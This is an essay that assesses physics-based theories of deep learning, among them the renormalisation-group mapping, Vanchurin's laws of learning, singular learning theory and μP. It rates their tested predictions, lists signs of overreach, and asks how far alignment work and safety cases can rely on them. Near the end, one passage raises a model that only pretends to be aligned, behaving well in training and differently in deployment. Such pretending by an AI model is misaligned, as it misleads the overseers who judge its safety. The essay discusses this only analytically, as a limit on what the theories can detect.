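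Physicists often apply the method to the Ising model, a simplified magnet made of spins that each equal +1 or −1. Neighbouring spins tend to agree, with a strength $J$. On a square grid, one new spin can stand for each 2-by-2 block. In a one-dimensional chain, it is enough to drop every other spin. The correlation between neighbours in a long chain is $\tanh J$, and across two steps it is the square of that, so the new strength $J'$ satisfies

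$$\tanh J'=\tanh^2 J$$

Starting from $J=1$, three rounds give 0.66, 0.35 and 0.11. Seen from far enough away, the spins look independent.

*An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) connected this procedure to restricted Boltzmann machines. These networks assign a probability proportional to $e^{-E(v,h)}$ to each configuration of visible units $v$, which represent the data, and hidden units $h$. Training adjusts the energy $E$ so that the distribution of the visible units matches that of the data. The machines can be stacked, with the hidden units of one serving as the data for the next.

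The physicist Leo Kadanoff had devised a version of renormalisation with a similar structure. It links the original spins $v$ to a smaller set of coarse spins $h$ through a function $T$, then sums over the originals:

$$e^{-H'(h)}=\sum_v e^{\,T(v,h)-H(v)}$$

Here $H$ is the energy of the original system and $H'$ is the energy of the coarse one. Mehta and Schwab set $T(v,h)=H(v)-E(v,h)$. The two $H(v)$ terms cancel and leave $\sum_v e^{-E(v,h)}$, which also determines the probabilities of the hidden units. The coarse spins and the hidden units therefore have the same distribution.

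The proof is correct, but it works for any $E$, including that of a machine with random weights. So on its own it has no bearing on what training does. Mehta and Schwab add that an exact renormalisation must meet a further condition, later called the trace condition:

$$\sum_h e^{\,T(v,h)}=1\quad\text{for every } v$$

With their choice of $T$, this amounts to requiring that the machine has learned the data's distribution perfectly. In practice neither procedure is exact, and Mehta and Schwab acknowledge that the approximations differ. Kadanoff's method minimises a difference in free energy, while training minimises the KL divergence between the data and the model.

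They also trained a stack with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on samples from a 40-by-40 Ising grid, just above the temperature at which the magnet loses its overall order. Each hidden unit came to depend on a compact patch of the grid, and the patches grew from layer to layer, much as in block averaging. They found this surprising because the design didn't specify which spins were neighbours. However, they had included a penalty that pushes connections towards zero, set strong enough to stop units from connecting to everything. A unit that can keep only a few connections will probably keep them to spins that vary together, which in this model are neighbours. Local patches are therefore fairly weak evidence of renormalisation.

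### The renormalised dog

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, objected that a coarse description can preserve the free energy without preserving the distribution of the data. Their counterexample works even for a fair coin, to which one can attach a second variable that keeps the free energy the same but makes the coin land heads 90% of the time.

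Schwab and Mehta (2016) replied in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*. They agreed with the point about free energy and said they had never claimed otherwise. Their mapping relies on the stricter trace condition, which the counterexample violates. For the coin, the sum is 1.8 for heads and 0.2 for tails, when both should be 1. They conceded that a typo in the 2014 paper might have caused the confusion, since it presented the trace condition and equal free energies as equivalent, when the trace condition implies equal free energies but not the reverse.

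In the final version of their paper, Lin and colleagues accept this explanation but not the conclusion. They object that any two systems that don't interact also satisfy the trace condition, so by that standard "a cat in a thermal bath is a renormalized dog". They argue that renormalisation needs a prior decision about which features matter. For example, someone who wants to know whether a liquid will burn a finger needs its temperature, not the position of every particle. A network that learns from unlabelled data starts with no such decision.

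Schwab and Mehta successfully defended their equation against the counterexample. But if an unrelated cat and dog can meet the condition, meeting it doesn't show that hidden units capture large-scale features.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, tested the disputed question with an experiment. They used a model in which dominoes cover a grid so that every site belongs to exactly one domino. Physicists already knew that the model's large-scale behaviour depends on patterns that act like an electric field. Koch-Janusz and Ringel added pairs of spins that were strongly correlated with each other and with nothing else, which created a conspicuous pattern that was irrelevant at large scales.

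A standard Boltzmann machine with few hidden units learned the irrelevant pairs. With more units it also learned domino patterns, but the wrong ones. This makes sense, because it is trained to reproduce the data, which includes the pairs. A second network was trained instead to maximise the mutual information between its hidden units and the surroundings of the patch they described. It found the field patterns and ignored the pairs. On the two-dimensional Ising model, the same method rediscovered 2-by-2 blocks and located the critical temperature to within 1%. It also estimated the exponent that describes how quickly the range of correlations grows near that temperature, giving 1.0 ± 0.15 against an exact value of 1.

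Koch-Janusz and Ringel conclude that the very general claims of 2014 are false, but they don't fully agree with Lin and colleagues. A network can renormalise if its training objective leads it to, but the algebra of the mapping doesn't include that objective.

Other work supports this. *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow* (2018) notes that Mehta and Schwab hadn't shown explicitly that the learned weights generate renormalisation transformations. *A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group* (2023) directly compared each layer's weights with Ising renormalisation. The blocks looked similar, but the numbers were inconsistent even for this simple model of a magnet.

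Some papers still adopted the stronger reading. A review, *Machine Learning for Condensed Matter Physics* (2020), describes the mapping as a very rigorous framework that could explain how deep networks learn. *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group* (2022) offers a proof that training and renormalisation both bring the coupling of a one-dimensional Ising chain to zero. It concludes that deep networks perform well in many situations because they do "the same thing as the renormalization group". But a coupling of zero only means that the spins have become independent, and many procedures could produce that result. A one-dimensional magnet is also very different from the photographs and text that deep networks learn from.

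### Vanchurin's laws of learning

*Towards a theory of machine learning* (Vanchurin, 2020) proposes a thermodynamics of learning in which the energy is a "bulk loss" $H$ rather than the usual loss. With the network's input and correct output fixed, the hidden neurons take whatever activities come closest to what their inputs dictate. $H$ is the sum of the squared mismatches that remain, taken over all neurons. Vanchurin then assumes that the network's states have probabilities proportional to $e^{-H/T}$, like the states of a gas at temperature $T$.

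The derivation makes three assumptions: averages over time equal averages over this distribution, the distribution is Gaussian, and the free energy splits into one part that depends only on temperature and another that depends only on the weights. The entropy then splits as well, into a thermodynamic part $S_0$ and a part $C$ that Vanchurin calls complexity. With $U$ for the average bulk loss, the laws are

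$$dU=T\,dS_0+T\,dC\qquad\text{(first law)}$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}(S_0+C)\le 0\qquad\text{(second law)}$$

The first law follows mostly from the definition of free energy as $U$ minus $T$ times the entropy. If free energy and temperature both stay constant, any change in $U$ must equal $T$ times the change in entropy. Vanchurin assumes that both stay constant in moves between equilibrium states, but elsewhere in the paper expects the temperature to fall and the free energy to rise during learning, so it is unclear how the law applies to an ordinary training run. The second law is more interesting because it could be false, but Vanchurin argues for it only informally.

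Several of the quantities are measurable. Let $w$ be the matrix of connection strengths and $f'$ the slopes of the neurons' activation functions. Complexity depends on the eigenvalues of

$$G=(I-f'w)^{\mathsf T}(I-f'w)$$

and equals minus half the sum of the logarithms of the large ones, plus a constant. For two neurons joined by a single connection, with a slope of 1, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1 if the strength is 0, 2.62 and 0.38 if it is 1, and 5.83 and 0.17 if it is 2. Complexity falls from 0 to −0.48 to −0.88, leaving out the constant. So "complexity" can fall simply because connections get stronger, whatever the network is learning. A network that memorises random labels might well show the same decline.

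Vanchurin tested the theory on two tanh networks that learned to read handwritten digits. One had a hidden layer of 60 neurons, and the other had hidden layers of 40 and 20. The theory favours networks in which the logarithms of the eigenvalues have a skewed distribution. After 10,000 epochs the skewness was −1.7 in the deeper network and near zero in the shallower one, as predicted. But much of this contrast comes from how the neurons are connected. Even without training, a chain of three neurons with both connection strengths set to 1 has eigenvalues whose logarithms are negatively skewed (−1.62, 0.44 and 1.18). The experiment doesn't establish that skewness makes learning more efficient.

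Complexity also fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the bulk loss, which Vanchurin takes as agreement with the second law. The slope was 1.25 when the sum covered the 20 largest eigenvalues and 1.41 when it covered 834 of the 854. Vanchurin expected thermodynamic entropy to fall at roughly the same rate, but the paper's own formula gives entropy a slope of half the number of large eigenvalues, which would be 10 or 417. The measurements therefore support the near-linear relationship but not the expected match in rates.

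For about 10,000 epochs the ordinary loss barely moved while the bulk loss kept falling, and then the ordinary loss suddenly dropped. This may be the most useful observation, because if the bulk loss predicted such drops in other networks, it would be valuable whether or not learning has laws of thermodynamics.

### The world as a neural network

In *The world as a neural network* (2020), Vanchurin proposes that the universe is, at its most fundamental level, a neural network. He argues that a network's weights approximately follow the Madelung equations, a way of writing quantum mechanics, when they are near equilibrium, with free energy as the phase of the wave, and that they follow classical mechanics further from equilibrium. He also argues that the equations of general relativity appear if the neurons' states are assumed to produce entropy in a suitably symmetric way.

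Even if all the derivations are right, they would show only that some networks, under chosen conditions, behave like the physical world. They wouldn't show that the world is a network, since a spring can obey the same equation as a circuit without containing one. Supporting the proposal would require a measurement whose result depends on whether the world is a network or quantum mechanics and relativity hold for some other reason.

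In *Self-organized criticality in neural networks*, Katsnelson, Vanchurin and Westerhout (2021) report that learning tends to bring networks to a state with similar patterns across a wide range of scales. They say this supports the idea that the universe might be a neural network, because many physical and biological systems have such patterns. That support is very weak, since physicists can explain these patterns in many systems without learning. *Thermodynamics of Evolution and the Origin of Life* (2021) applies the same two laws to evolution and relies on the same assumptions.

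### Physics with checkable numbers

*Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning* (2016) makes a more modest claim. It treats a simple network as a physical device and proves that the information the network acquires cannot exceed the thermodynamic cost of learning. That cost is a physical quantity, whereas the temperature in Vanchurin's laws is a parameter inferred from the loss.

Mean-field calculations, which average out the interactions among neurons, don't require networks to be physical systems. Consider a deep, wide tanh network without biases, whose random starting weights have variance $\sigma^2/n$ in layers of $n$ neurons. For weak signals, each layer multiplies the average squared activity by about $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma^2=0.8$, only about 0.001% remains after 50 layers, so the input barely affects the output and training should be very difficult. With $\sigma^2=1$, the signal fades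 far more slowly. Anyone can check this by building the two networks. The mean-field account of modular addition also gave free energy values that, according to Vaintrob, experiments confirmed.

These calculations use the same mathematics as the more ambitious claims, but they start from a specified network and produce a quantitative prediction that could have been wrong.

### Renormalisation for AI safety

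Recent proposals take methods from renormalisation without claiming that networks already perform it. In *Opportunity Space*, Greenspan (2025) sets out an agenda developed with Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira at the research organisation PIBBSS. One part would model the source of the training data as a physical system, so that researchers could identify the data's structures at each scale without looking at a network. Another would treat a network's activations as a statistical system and coarse-grain them.

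*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) sets more specific goals. It calls for a measure of which features matter at a given scale, and for guarantees, or at least diagnostics, of when someone studying a network can safely ignore finer detail. The coarse-graining could apply to tokens, weights, activations or data. The blog *Fruit of Preterition* takes up the agenda and says it is appealing because researchers now tend to find a network's important variables by eye, while a principled method would derive them.

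In physics, a calculation can justify ignoring detail. Lin and colleagues give the example of simple random images whose statistics depend on a series of parameters, each describing finer variation than the last. Averaging 2-by-2 blocks of pixels multiplies the first parameter by 4, leaves the second unchanged and divides the third by 4. After five rounds the third is 1,024 times smaller, so a physicist can drop it.

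Neither agenda has yet produced a comparable calculation for a trained language model. The 2026 paper describes its framework as one its proponents aim to build, and notes that even in physics renormalisation is a family of techniques with no single recipe.

A worst-case guarantee will be especially hard to obtain because small details can matter a lot in language. "Do not delete the files" differs from "Do delete the files" by one word, which a summary that was accurate on average could omit. Lin and colleagues' objection applies here too, since someone must first decide what counts as relevant. For safety, that would be whatever affects dangerous behaviour, including behaviour so rare that it hardly changes the average loss.

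Researchers could test this agenda without settling whether deep learning is renormalisation. They could use a coarse-graining method to predict which details of a model's activations are safe to discard and how much removing them could change its outputs. They would then remove those details, and another team would search for inputs for which the prediction fails. The method would also need to beat simpler ways of choosing what to remove, such as discarding the directions in which activations vary least.

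## Which predictions held, and the signs of overreach

The table lists the sharpest testable claim from each framework. Infinite-width theory has two rows because the fixed-kernel limit and the limit behind μP fared very differently.

| Framework | Sharpest prediction | Made in advance? | Tested by | Outcome | What survived in weaker form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy principle | ten early sessions are enough to forecast how a neuron culture will respond 90 sessions later | partly: the forecast used early firing, but the sorting of electrodes used all sessions | Isomura and colleagues | held, but the main text compares no rival rule | a learning rule for neurons in a dish |
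| Information bottleneck | after fitting, layers discard information about the input, which makes networks generalise | yes, for networks other than the original one | Saxe and colleagues, Goldfeld and colleagues, Lorenzen and colleagues | failed as a general rule | late clustering in some networks; a proved bound with an extra term |
| Singular learning theory | data chosen to change λ will change which of two perfect rules a network learns | yes | Wang and Murfet | both shifts occurred, one without the predicted change in λ | useful measurements of the loss near trained parameters |
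| Infinite width, fixed kernel | wide networks train like a kernel method | yes | Jacot and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, Chizat and colleagues, Vyas and colleagues | held for very wide networks, failed for most practical ones | an approximation for some fine-tuning |
| Infinite width, μP | the best learning rate stays the same as width grows | yes | Yang and colleagues, then other groups | held, with help from settings such as weight decay | a simpler rule for the embedding layer gives most of the benefit |
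| Renormalisation mapping | trained networks pick out large-scale features | only as an interpretation of the algebra | Koch-Janusz and Ringel | failed for a standard machine, held for a network trained to do it | methods for choosing which detail to ignore |
| Vanchurin's laws | "complexity" and thermodynamic entropy fall at about the same rate | unclear: one paper contains both theory and test | Vanchurin | the rates implied by the paper don't match | a possible warning of sudden drops in loss |

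The information bottleneck is the hardest framework to judge on whether its predictions came before the results. According to *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), the predictions about training were based on the 2017 plots, and the shedding of redundant information was an explanation of those plots. The compression phase was therefore an observation in the original tanh network and became a prediction only when people expected it in other networks. In a later test on handwritten digits, *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression after fitting. It did find an earlier compression phase, but this came while the loss was falling fastest, which is not when the theory predicts it.

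Counting failed predictions would unfairly favour the free energy principle over the information bottleneck, because the free energy principle makes few predictions by itself that could fail. In *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, Gershman (2019) concludes that the principle has no fixed set of distinctive claims, because its claims change with the assumptions researchers make. Gershman doesn't think this is necessarily bad, provided that researchers can check the assumptions in each application. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) still gives generality as the core criticism of the principle, and contrasts it with integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that people criticise for being too precise.

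Most of the strong claims did poorly in independent tests, but μP did much better. This is probably in part because its prediction specifies the network, the optimiser and the quantity to measure, which leaves little to adjust after the test.

### Seven signs

Overreach means claiming more than the theorem, the assumptions or the measurements support. These cases suggest seven signs of it:

- **One word covers several quantities.** Conklin and colleagues describe language models as retaining only the relevant information in their training data, but they measure how hidden states vary with the input. "Compression" can mean either.
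- **The limit in which a theorem holds disappears when people apply it.** Watanabe's expansion keeps the network fixed while the data grow without bound. Vaintrob objects that researchers use it to explain networks with so many parameters that the limit may never be relevant.
- **The claim narrows under challenge while the slogan stays.** Murfet conceded that singular learning theory doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalise well, yet a summary of Hoogland's 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, begins by saying that it does. Another summary of the same talk says only that the theory "seeks to understand and predict" generalisation.
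- **The result depends on the measuring instrument.** In information-plane studies, the choice of estimator can decide whether compression appears at all, and Spiridonov and colleagues were still warning about this in October 2026.
- **The success follows from an older, weaker idea.** If an animal only perceives and doesn't act, Gershman shows, the free energy principle makes the same predictions as the older hypothesis that brains follow Bayes' rule.
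- **Proponents design the test.** VERSES built the ten games on which its agent AXIOM beat DreamerV3, and the games suited AXIOM's assumptions about objects.
- **Every outcome fits.** Friston wrote in *Life as we know it* that any system with a random dynamical attractor (roughly, a set of states that it keeps returning to) will "appear to" minimise free energy. An animal that leaves a dark room fits this description, and so does one that stays.

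### The charge against natural selection

These signs may not be fully reliable, since critics have accused even natural selection, one of the best-supported ideas in science, of fitting every outcome. Friston and two colleagues relied on this precedent in 2012. Colombo and Wright quote them as calling the tautology in the free energy principle "deliberate" and the same as the one in natural selection: I am here because I am fit, and I am fit because I am here.

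TalkOrigins, an archive of replies to creationist arguments, traces the charge of tautology to Samuel Butler, who called natural selection a "truism" in 1879. The blog post *The tautology problem* (2009) dates it to around 1958, the centenary of the theory, so perhaps it only became popular then. In 1869, Darwin had made the charge easier to bring by adding Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" to a chapter title in *On the Origin of Species*.

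The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known version. *What Did Karl Popper Really Say About Evolution?* (Sonleitner, 1986) collects the relevant passages. Popper accepted that species had evolved and thought this could be tested, but he had doubts about natural selection as the explanation. If the only way to find out which animals are fittest is to see which survive, then "the fittest survive" is "almost a tautology". He called the theory a metaphysical research programme, meaning a possible framework for testable theories.

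*Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?* (Dolbeault, 2024) retells Popper's thought experiment about life on Mars. If explorers found exactly three species of bacteria there, a Darwinian would say that only these three were well enough adapted to survive, even though Darwinism might seem to predict a great variety of life. The Darwinian would give the same answer if they found one species or none. Popper thought that the theory does predict gradual change, but so do some of its rivals, such as certain versions of Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life.

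In 1978 Popper announced a "recantation". He now thought natural selection could be stated in a testable form, and that this form had exceptions. Sonleitner treats this as an admission of error. Dolbeault thinks Popper changed very little, because he made the theory testable by leaving out sexual selection, in which traits spread because they help win mates. On his reading, peacocks' tails refute this narrow theory, but the broader theory that includes sexual selection remains hard to test. Dolbeault seems right about what Popper did, but a broad theory can also become testable when biologists apply it to a particular population.

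To do this they need a measure of fitness other than survival. *tautology 3 the problem spreads* describes the usual solution, which is to define fitness as the number of offspring an animal with certain traits is expected to have, instead of the number it actually has. Suppose biologists release light and dark mice onto dark soil. They estimate, from how easily owls spot each colour, that a light mouse has a 50% chance of surviving the winter and a dark mouse 60%. With ten of each, more light mice than dark will survive about a quarter of the time, so the fitter mice don't win by definition. With thousands of each, a win for the light mice would show that something was wrong with the estimate or with the account of selection behind it.

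Colombo and Wright consider a similar solution for the free energy principle. If its probabilities are real tendencies, like a die's tendency to land on an odd number more often than on a three, then predictions about an animal can fail. But someone first has to specify the animal's possible states and how likely each one is. They report the objection that organisms change too much over their lives and over generations for anyone to list those states in advance. Friston's comparison leaves out that biologists dealt with the tautology by finding a way to estimate fitness without looking at who survived. A free energy theorist would need to do the same for the animal's model.

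### Early thermodynamics

Early thermodynamics also showed several of the signs of overreach. In 1824 Sadi Carnot derived the maximum efficiency of a heat engine while wrongly treating heat as a fluid that is never used up. In 1847 Hermann von Helmholtz wrote about the conservation of "force", meaning what physicists now call energy. Mercury and alcohol thermometers could give different readings for the same warm water, even if they were calibrated at the same two temperatures. In 1865 Rudolf Clausius extended the law of increasing entropy from engines to the entire universe.

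Yet by then the theory had passed a severe test. In 1849 James Thomson used Carnot's reasoning to calculate that pressure should lower the freezing point of water, which nobody had observed. In modern notation, the change in freezing temperature $T$ with pressure $P$ is

$$\frac{dT}{dP}=\frac{T\,\Delta V}{L}$$

where $\Delta V$ is the change in volume when a kilogram of ice melts and $L$ is the heat needed to melt it. Ice shrinks by about 0.00009 cubic metres per kilogram as it melts, and melting it takes about 334,000 joules. At 273 kelvin, the formula gives a fall of about 0.0075°C for each extra atmosphere of pressure. James's brother William, later Lord Kelvin, measured the effect the following year and found close agreement.

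The theorist's brother ran this test, so it shows one of the seven signs. It was still a good test because nobody could adjust the answer. The inputs came from measurements made for other purposes, and the predicted effect was tiny but definite.

### Which signs separate sound theories from empty ones?

A sign of overreach is informative only if it is more common among empty frameworks than among sound ones. Suppose there are 100 ambitious frameworks, of which 10 are sound. If 8 of the 10 sound ones and 81 of the 90 empty ones use a word ambiguously early on, a framework that does so has a 9% chance of being sound, compared with 10% for the whole group. If a different sign appears in 2 of the sound frameworks and 72 of the empty ones, a framework with that sign has a 3% chance of being sound, and one without it has a 31% chance.

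These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have collected real ones. Natural selection and thermodynamics show that a sound theory can have these signs, but they are famous for having succeeded, so they can't show how often theories with the same signs fail. The ranking below is therefore based on what each sign means, not on how often it has been right.

Ambiguous terms, measurement methods that disagree, and tests designed by proponents are mostly signs of a young theory. At first, hardly anyone else cares enough to test it, and good definitions often come out of the research itself. These signs are more worrying if they persist after critics have pointed them out and better methods exist. The problems have partly eased for the information bottleneck, since Lorenzen and colleagues could calculate the information in their networks exactly.

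An argument that doesn't state the limits within which a theory holds is usually a bad one, but the theory may still be useful. If a theorem needs infinite data, applying it to a small dataset requires further evidence, however old the theory is. Vaintrob compares singular learning theory to the harmonic oscillator, the physicist's model of a weight on a spring. Many systems behave like one for small movements, and the model teaches physicists a great deal even about systems that don't, but it would be a mistake to assume that any given system is one.

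The slogan is a poor guide to the theory behind it. Good researchers should narrow a claim after criticism, and the people who repeat the old version are often not the ones who narrowed it. "Survival of the fittest" misled readers for a century, but that didn't make natural selection less true. A slogan matters more when proponents use the broad version to attract interest and the narrow one to answer objections.

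When an older idea already explains a successful prediction, it is unclear how much the success supports the unifying theory. A unifying theory should reproduce what its predecessors got right, and Gershman acknowledges that some proponents see no point in looking for distinctive predictions, but answers that without them nobody can tell which assumption is responsible for a success or a failure. Predictive coding, for example, follows from the free energy principle only if one adds a layered model of the world, beliefs that treat its parts as independent and Gaussian, a quadratic approximation to the free energy, and gradient descent. Gershman thinks that this combination has ample experimental support, whereas Colombo and Wright cite a review that found the evidence inconclusive. Even if Gershman is right, the evidence supports the combination more than the free energy principle itself.

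The remaining sign, that every outcome fits, is probably the most informative. But almost any general theory fits every outcome until someone fills in the details, so the sign counts against a framework only if researchers can't fill them in before they see the result. James Thomson could look up how much ice shrinks, and the biologists could estimate how well owls see mice. If researchers can identify an animal's model only by watching what the animal does and choosing a model to match, the fit provides no evidence. A framework that has this problem for decades, despite many attempts to fix it, is more likely to be empty than one that has only just been proposed.

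### Overreach by critics

Critics of these frameworks make comparable mistakes, such as treating a theorem as refuted because it is unfalsifiable. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) accepts that no experiment can test the free energy principle, but suggests a better way to criticise such results. It points out that if physicists had found that most physical systems don't obey any principle of least action, the mathematics would still have been correct, but only a curiosity. Critics can therefore accept a theorem and ask how many real systems meet its conditions, and what people have learned by applying it to them.

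Gomez-Marin, in *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, quotes the biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin: "a theory that can explain everything explains nothing". But Gomez-Marin adds that no single odd finding could refute Darwin's theory either, and that Friston's free energy principle might likewise offer a powerful way of seeing things. This criticism is fairer than demanding one decisive experiment. Proponents such as Ramstead and colleagues do invite harsher criticism when they write that the principle is "uniquely, the ideal model of generic systems in statistical physics".

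Critics can also keep raising an objection after it has been answered well. A review of the book *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* notes that the dark-room objection appears in recent work by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, and repeats the usual reply that surprise is relative to a model.

Treating the failure of one estimator as the failure of a theory is also a mistake. Fixed bins showed no compression in ReLU networks, but *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports compression with methods that adjust to each network's activity. According to Geiger, the compression in that study came sometimes early in training and sometimes late, depending on the starting weights, so the result doesn't support the original claim of two phases either. Saxe and colleagues largely avoided this mistake by trying other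 estimators and by testing the claims about batch noise and generalisation separately. Citing only their binned ReLU plots makes a much weaker case. No plot of this kind affects the generalisation bound that Kawaguchi and colleagues proved.

Finally, critics sometimes rely on a counterexample that nobody has checked. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse called it "fairly easy to see" that $x^4$ has a lower learning coefficient than the constant function in the 15-parameter polynomial, but the two coefficients are equal. Murfet replied without working out which was lower, admitted being unsure, and agreed that some such example must exist. Skalse then corrected the training point but kept the claim. Other examples support Skalse's conclusion, so the error did little harm, but readers could have taken the polynomial as proof of something it doesn't show. Lin and colleagues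 made a similar mistake with their biased coin.

Foré suggested that Skalse's post begin with a table comparing what people want from singular learning theory with its current results. Proponents could use the same table, which would make it harder for them to imply that they have answered a question they haven't. It would also make it harder for critics to treat an unanswered question as a mistake in the mathematics.

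## How much weight a framework deserves in alignment work

A framework that derives many facts from one principle seems more credible than a list of separate rules, but philosophers disagree about whether it should. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that unification is what makes a theory explanatory, because it leaves fewer facts to accept without a reason. The kinetic theory of gases, for example, replaced several separate gas laws with one account of moving molecules. For Philip Kitcher, a theory unifies if scientists can derive many conclusions from a few patterns of argument, and if those patterns strictly limit which arguments fit them. Without that limit, the best theory would be "God wants it, and whatever God wants happens", which yields any conclusion.

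These are accounts of explanation, so they leave open whether a unifying theory is more likely to be true.

### When unification is evidence

Myrvold (2003), in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, argues that a theory gains support when it makes one phenomenon informative about another. One example compares Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy with Copernicus's Sun-centred system. Seen from Earth, Mars usually drifts one way against the stars but sometimes reverses for a while. In Ptolemy's system, an astronomer has to set the interval between reversals separately. In Copernicus's system, Mars seems to reverse whenever Earth overtakes it, so the lengths of the two planets' years determine the interval:

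$$\frac{1}{1/365.25-1/687}\approx 780\text{ days}$$

Suppose an astronomer who uses Ptolemy's system considers ten values of the interval equally likely. The observed value then has a probability of 0.1 under Ptolemy's system and about 1 under Copernicus's, so it favours Copernicus by 10 to 1. This follows from Bayes' theorem, and Myrvold doesn't need to assume that nature is simple.

Myrvold adds in *On the Evidential Import of Unification* (2017) that tracing several phenomena to a common origin gives a theory no further support of this kind. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid review the objections in *Unification and Surprise* (2025). Marc Lange objected that Myrvold's account would let someone gain support for a theory by joining two unrelated theories together. Thomas Blanchard pointed out that one can also guess that two quantities will stay correlated purely by chance. Such a guess makes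 each quantity informative about the other but explains nothing, so Blanchard would give it a lower prior probability.

Castellani and colleagues propose that unification supports a theory when people who understood the field had good reason to doubt that any unified theory would fit the facts. Conspiracy theories fail this test because anyone can link almost any set of events through a hidden plot.

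The same test helps separate unification from redescription. A researcher can name two measurements and check whether the framework helps predict one from the other. Taking logarithms turns any table of probabilities into a table of energies, which helps explain why theorists can describe a lizard, a thermometer and a dish of neurons as minimising free energy. But they need a new model for each, so the lizard's behaviour doesn't help predict how the neurons will change their connections. By contrast, under μP, the best learning rate for a small network helps predict the best rate for a large one. Hoogland's *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* describes a similar link for a Bayesian learner, where the rise in loss from perturbing the weights helps estimate how well the learner will predict new data.

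### What a successful prediction is worth

Let the hypothesis be that a framework is a sound guide to how real networks learn. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' theorem then says

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose a researcher gives a framework a 10% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 9. Five independent retrodictions, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, have a combined ratio of $1.2^5$, or 2.49, and raise that probability to about 22%. A single novel prediction with a ratio of 10 would raise it from 10% to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but retrodictions usually deserve low ratios, because theorists who already know the answer can adjust their assumptions to fit it.

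| Evidence | Combined ratio | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 10% |
| five independent retrodictions | 2.5 | 22% |
| one novel prediction | 10 | 53% |
| the same prediction, shared with a plausible rival | 1.8 | 17% |
| the same prediction, picked from ten tests | 1.6 | 15% |
| one success and one failure, equally sharp | 1.1 | 11% |

The novel prediction in the table has a 90% chance of success if the framework is sound and a 9% chance if it isn't. Suppose that if the framework is unsound, there is an even chance that a rival is right, and that the result also has a 90% chance under that rival. The result's probability if the framework is unsound then rises from 9% to 49.5%, and the ratio of the two probabilities falls from 10 to 1.8.

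Selective reporting weakens the evidence in a similar way. If a team runs ten such tests of an unsound framework, it has a 61% chance of getting at least one success to publish. A reader who sees only that success should use a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If the team published all ten results and nine were failures, the reader's belief in the framework should drop to almost zero.

If all five retrodictions depend on the same convenient assumption, together they provide little more evidence than one would, and the belief rises only to about 12%.

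### Four uses, with rising demands

A belief of 53% might be plenty for one purpose and far too low for another, because mistakes differ in how much they cost.

A framework needs very little support to be useful as a source of ideas. Testing an idea from a doubtful theory takes one experiment, and if the experiment works, the result doesn't depend on the theory being right. The framework's ideas only need to succeed about as often, for the same effort, as ideas from elsewhere. The free energy principle could meet this standard even if its critics are right about everything else.

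Researchers should calibrate a new measure against known answers, check that it doesn't depend on arbitrary settings, and show that it reveals something missed by a measure that needs less compute. The theory behind it needn't be true, since thermometers were useful even when physicists thought heat was a fluid. The local learning coefficient has passed some of these checks on deep linear networks. But in Pythia-1B, it was a much poorer guide to which components mattered when the brackets came from natural text, so researchers would have to recalibrate it for each kind of task.

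Before a framework guides training choices, several independent groups should have changed training as it recommends and gotten the predicted result, on models similar to the ones developers plan to train. The recommendation should also beat a simple rule of thumb. μP comes closest to this standard, partly because a bad learning rate soon shows up in the loss. Alignment mistakes may not show up there. For example, if developers choose data to make a model report its own errors when nobody is checking, the loss won't show whether they succeeded. They would need a test like the bracket one that distinguished nesting from counting, using cases the training data didn't cover.

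A framework's claim needs the strongest support when it is a premise in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developers would have to check the conditions of the theorem behind the claim on the model itself, because evidence about networks in general isn't enough, and calculate how wrong the conclusion could be if those conditions hold only approximately. They would also have to show that the result covers the inputs the model will meet in use, and have another team try to refute it. Even at 95% confidence, there is a one in twenty chance that the premise is false, so a careful developer would want other safeguards that don't depend on the same theory.

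### Rare failures and particular models

Simon and colleagues write that the emerging theory favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. That suits an engineer who wants to forecast the loss, but safety often depends on rare events. If a model behaves dangerously on one prompt in ten million, and its loss on each of those prompts is 20 nats higher, its average loss rises by only 0.000002 nats, which nobody would notice. A model that receives 100 million prompts a day would still behave dangerously about ten times daily.

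Random testing is an inefficient way to find such a failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in ten million, testers would need to run about 30 million prompts, drawn from the same mix that users will send, without seeing a failure.

An average over training runs can also fail to describe any individual network. In Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, networks trained on one dataset had a mean score of about one half, because some had learned nesting and others only counting. An auditor with a theory that predicted this mean exactly would still have to guess which rule a given network had learned.

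A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* notes that behaving like a gas is a very general property, while how a piece of metal fatigues or fractures can depend on its particular details. Loss curves may be more like gas pressure, and dangerous behaviour more like fractures.

Hoogland hopes to extend theory beyond the training data using susceptibilities, which give the first term in a series describing how a model's behaviour changes as the data shift. More terms might cover larger shifts. But Hoogland warns that two models can behave identically in training and differently in deployment, for example because one is only pretending to be aligned. Extra terms won't reveal this difference if neither the data nor the measured property involves the situation in which the pretending model misbehaves.

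### Is theory worth the investment?

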